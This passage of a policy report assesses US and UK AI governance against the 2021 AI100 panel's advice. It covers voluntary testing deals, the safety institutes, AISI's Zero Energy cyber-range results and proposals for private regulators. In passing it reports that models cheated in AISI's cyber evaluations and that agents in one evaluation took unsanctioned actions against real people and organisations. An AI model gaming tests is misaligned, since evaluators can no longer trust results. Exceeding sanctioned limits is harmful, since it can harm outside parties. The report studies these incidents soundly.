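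Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. If the government found something alarming during its 30 days with a model, the order would give it no power to stop the release.

The White House said it finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that outsiders did not know whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

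There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. It is much harder to see why the rules on access and confidentiality must also be secret. Without seeing those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to the arrangement.

Later that month, the administration added another voluntary measure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits and internal controls, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

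A "morally binding" commitment is very close to the unenforced company principles that the panel criticised in 2021. A public promise can have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but the commission would have to be willing to act and the promise would have to be specific enough for a company to break.

Congress could make any of this binding, and several members have tried. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would set national duties for frontier developers and, Pillsbury notes, temporarily override certain state laws. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name mentions independent evaluation and reporting. The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working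 on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block releases, and override state AI laws.

After the November elections, Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly once the next Congress begins, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026). One of them, Hickenlooper (2026), wrote to two senior colleagues on 19 November that the Senate "is acting too slowly". He proposed a select committee on AI and support for third-party evaluation, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again.

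Enforceable oversight is scored *partly adopted*, but the part that bound companies did not last. Between early 2024 and January 2025, developers had a legal duty to report but not to act on what they found. Since then, federal oversight of frontier models under these orders has depended on the companies' consent. The part that remains is the right to human review under M-25-21, which gives people some recourse against the government's own use of AI but none against a company's.

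### Public money

The panel's firmest advice was to spend more. An executive order can redirect existing money, but new money requires an act of Congress, so the orders are weak evidence of whether the government followed this advice, and budget figures matter more. Those figures are easy to misread because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Comparable with the panel's $1.5 billion? |
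|---|---|---|
| About $1.5 billion, 2020 | Unclassified federal AI research and development | This is the baseline |
| About $1.7 billion, fiscal 2022 | AI research and development outside the defence department | Roughly |
| $20.4 billion, 2013–2024 | Federal AI contracts and grants | No, because it includes purchases of AI products and services |
| $285.9 billion, 2025 | Private investment in American AI companies | No, because most of it is not research and none of it is public |

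The 2022 figure comes from the 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index, and the last two come from the 2026 edition. Prices rose by about 13 percent between 2020 and 2022, which would account for nearly all the apparent growth in research money. A clear figure for 2026 is harder to give, partly because agencies increasingly do AI research inside programmes with other names.

The $20.4 billion works out at $1.7 billion a year. The gap between this and the private figure is certainly huge, as the panel had already remarked in 2021, but the ratio of about 170 to 1 isn't a meaningful measure of it. The government figure is a twelve-year average of purchases, mostly from before the boom, while the private figure covers investors' stakes in companies in a single record year.

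The panel took its $1.5 billion figure from a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. A better benchmark is the commission's 2021 recommendation that the government double its non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the same target in 2024, but no budget since has come near it.

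The panel also wanted money for regulation, and the record on this is poor. In 2024, while NIST was working through its tasks under Order 14110, Congress cut the agency's budget by about a tenth. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though it meant to spare AI research. Congress rejected most of the cut. Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for using AI in scientific research, depends on Congress for funds, as does Order 14409.

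On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14277, which created a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students. It told the Education Department to favour AI when awarding existing teacher-training grants, and asked for partnerships with companies to produce teaching materials. This fits the spirit of the panel's advice about preparing children for "a world infused with AI applications". But the order provided no new money and set no education standards, which the panel had asked governments to support and which federal law leaves to the states. The Education Department was supposed to carry it out, but a month earlier Trump had ordered the education secretary to start closing the department.

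The advice on public money is scored *partly adopted*. Research funding grew slightly on the closest available comparison, schools received attention and redirected grants, and funding for regulation did not keep up with the workload.

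## Did the UK and US safety institutes supply the testing and expertise the panel asked for?

The panel took its examples of regulatory science and testing from two American agencies that also write rules. At the Food and Drug Administration, for example, scientists work out how to measure whether a scanner reliably finds tumours, and reviewers use that method to decide whether a company may sell its scanner. The drone test sites that AI100 praised provide similar evidence for the Federal Aviation Administration's airspace rules. In both agencies, the evidence reaches people who can refuse permission, and the AI safety institutes should be held to the same standard.

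Even when testing informs rules, the rules can take years. The FAA chose its first drone test sites in December 2013. It issued rules for small drones flown within the operator's sight in 2016, but did not propose general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight until August 2025.

### Two institutes, five names

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute in early November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that had started that spring with £100 million. The American institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. Neither government passed a law to create its institute, so later governments could rename and redirect them without legislative approval.

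Both governments renamed their institutes and changed their remits in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept its work on cyber and biological risks, and also had to assess foreign models and guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

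The American body has since changed its name again. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which fits President Trump's September order on the term. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

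AISI is in much better shape. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 (AI Security Institute, *Updates on AISI's work*), and in its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable models of their time). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with attracting talented people at salaries below the private sector's. The 2021 panel called for technical expertise inside government only for military AI, but AISI is a good civilian version of it.

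Both institutes get access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. At the Bletchley summit, leading developers accepted that governments could test their models before release, and AISI had begun doing so by February 2024. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. The first joint tests covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI added a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

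### The test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into on its own. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, did not deliberately leave a weak route for a model to find.

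*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main numbers for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested.

| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

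Twelve runs is a small sample, but twelve successes in a row are still informative. If a model's true success rate on this network were *p*, the chance of that result would be *p*¹², which is below 5 percent when *p* is under about 0.78. So GPT-6.2 Astra very probably beats Zero Energy more than three times in four. This estimate applies only to this network under these conditions, and AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on it.

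Models are also improving quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier AI Security Institute (AISI) range with 32 steps and weak defences. According to AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

The test conditions matter a lot for what anyone should conclude. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits:

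- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems.
- A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details.
- The models had no internet access.

The setup error and the missing defenders made the task easier. The network's small size could have made it harder, because there were fewer ways in, or easier, because a small network is simpler to navigate. AISI plans to run the next version from starting points both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the error helped. It regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what these models can do.

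The result supports OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

### What could a regulator do with the result?

Constantin reports that AISI spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and finished on 13 November. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November. A regulator with the FAA's powers would have had about four days to read the results and decide whether to object, but Britain has no such regulator, and AISI cannot block a release.

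The public saw AISI's findings later, about two weeks after the launch. The reports on the two joint tests in 2024 also came out after release, about four weeks after for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about two weeks after for o1. Developers can act on such tests before release, but customers and legislators learn the results only once the model is on sale.

Even a regulator with the power to refuse a model would have needed more evidence. A test without safeguards measures the capabilities an attacker would have after stealing the model or defeating its protections. This helps a regulator decide how well a developer must guard the model, or how carefully it must vet customers who want fewer restrictions. To decide whether the public version is safe enough to sell, a regulator would also want tests with the safeguards on, preferably with defenders trying to stop the attack.

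According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for broader access. AISI's influence on these measures is hard to tell, since OpenAI had itself rated the model Critical. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, which they can do without any new law. The EU's AI Office could go further by ordering a developer to reduce a risk, though it would probably want to run its own evaluation first.

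Much of AISI's other work examines how much to trust such tests, which is regulatory science in a fairly strict sense. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that limiting the computing power a model can use during a test changes the result, so a regulator who wrote a test into law would need to specify the limit.

AISI's testing has also gone wrong. During what it called a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI published a report on the incident, changed its security and investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had behaved that way. At a drone test site, such a report would go straight to the people drafting the rules, but the British government was not drafting any rules that AISI's report could inform.

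The US has more testing planned than results to show. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But NIST isn't a regulator. The centre's research is unpublished and the White House's voluntary testing framework was still secret in September, so state legislators and Congress have little of this evidence to work from.

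The advice on regulatory science scores *partly adopted*. Britain has taken up the science and kept it going but has not connected it to a rule-maker. The US set up something similar and then let it weaken. The panel backed this advice firmly, so the part not adopted counts against the score.

The panel's advice on experiments, testing and certification was also *partly adopted*. The institutes' testing goes well beyond the panel's examples and was still running in Britain in December 2026, but neither institute certifies that a model is safe.

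### Should access stay voluntary?

In early December the UK's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, since frontier development is concentrated in the US and China (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). AISI's relationships with developers are also valuable. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the US and China while they build increasingly powerful agents. A company may share more with researchers than with an authority that could fine it, and tests that change every few months are awkward to write into law.

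Three weeks earlier, a House of Commons committee with a Labour chair and majority had come close to the opposite view from the Labour government's. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI's access has been under threat and depends entirely on the developers' goodwill.

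Another problem with voluntary access is that the companies most willing to open their models to testers are probably not the ones that most need testing. AISI does not need a developer's cooperation to test models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it cannot get the same access to a closed model if the developer refuses.

Reynolds's argument has some force for Britain, a fairly small market that a company could skip or serve late. It would be weaker against a law that demanded only the access the EU can already demand, because companies that sell in both places would have little extra to do. It hardly works for the US, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. American opponents of compulsory testing have to rely on other objections, mainly that it would slow the country down in its competition with China.

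The worry about candour is reasonable but seems manageable. American aviation combines compulsory accident investigations with a confidential scheme, run by NASA since 1976, in which pilots report their own mistakes. A government could likewise compel a basic set of tests and leave deeper research to voluntary agreements. On balance, the case for some statutory access looks stronger, at least for models that their developers rate as Critical. A power to block releases is a harder question, because a regulator would need tests good enough to justify a refusal, and AISI's tests are only starting to reach that standard.

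### International coordination

In November 2024 the US hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members have run joint tests of models, including a 2025 exercise on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared testing practices.

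This is useful coordination among governments that mostly get along, but the panel hoped coordination would ease tensions as countries competed for dominance in AI. China isn't in the network, although it signed the Bletchley summit's declaration in 2023. Some of the joint work even measures that competition, as when AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. The gap between the US and Chinese governments was growing by the summer of 2026, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates.

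One of the 2026 AI100 panel's twelve main findings, as listed by Smith, is that AI governance is "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security", with little agreement among states on where it should go. The 2021 chapter had sounded more hopeful, citing new partnerships such as the G7's Global Partnership on AI and a US–EU initiative on technology. Both institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names, which fits the later finding, as does the headline of the British government's October 2026 package of measures, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

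This report scores international coordination as *partly adopted*. The network was still active in 2026, but its coordination does not cover the rivalry the panel wanted to calm. The score would be higher on a literal reading of the panel's phrase "some international coordination", which a single joint test would satisfy. The advice was weakly backed, so the score should carry little weight.

### Private regulators

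The paper behind the panel's last idea is *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and his co-author Gillian Hadfield, the panel member, is a law professor who advised OpenAI. AI100 had governments hiring the private regulators, but in the paper the regulated companies do the buying:

1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
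2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy regulation from one of them, and can choose which.
4. The government checks the results, and takes away the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition would push private regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and that they could hire experts whom governments can't afford. AISI's recruiting is some evidence that governments can afford such experts. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could choose the agency that would rate their mortgage securities most generously. The threat of regulators losing their licences is supposed to prevent this.

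That threat works only if the government can see the outcomes. It can count drone crashes, and the paper uses attacks on the AI in commercial drones as its worked example. But disasters such as an AI-run attack on a power grid are rare, and the government would learn very little from years without one about which regulators were doing their job. It would have to judge them by tests instead, so such a market would probably still need a public body like AISI to design the tests.

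No national government had set up such a market for AI by December 2026. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. The EU's notified bodies are the closest existing equivalent, since national authorities approve them and developers pay them, but they check products against official requirements rather than devising their own way of regulating.

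Companies otherwise still choose their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors. The audits in the White House's voluntary pact with developers don't solve this. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the pact lets companies define the scope of their own oversight, a job that Clark and Hadfield's scheme gives to the government.

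The proposal for private regulators is scored *not adopted*. The panel said only that the idea deserved "further consideration", and California's legislature did consider it, so this is the smallest miss of the nine.
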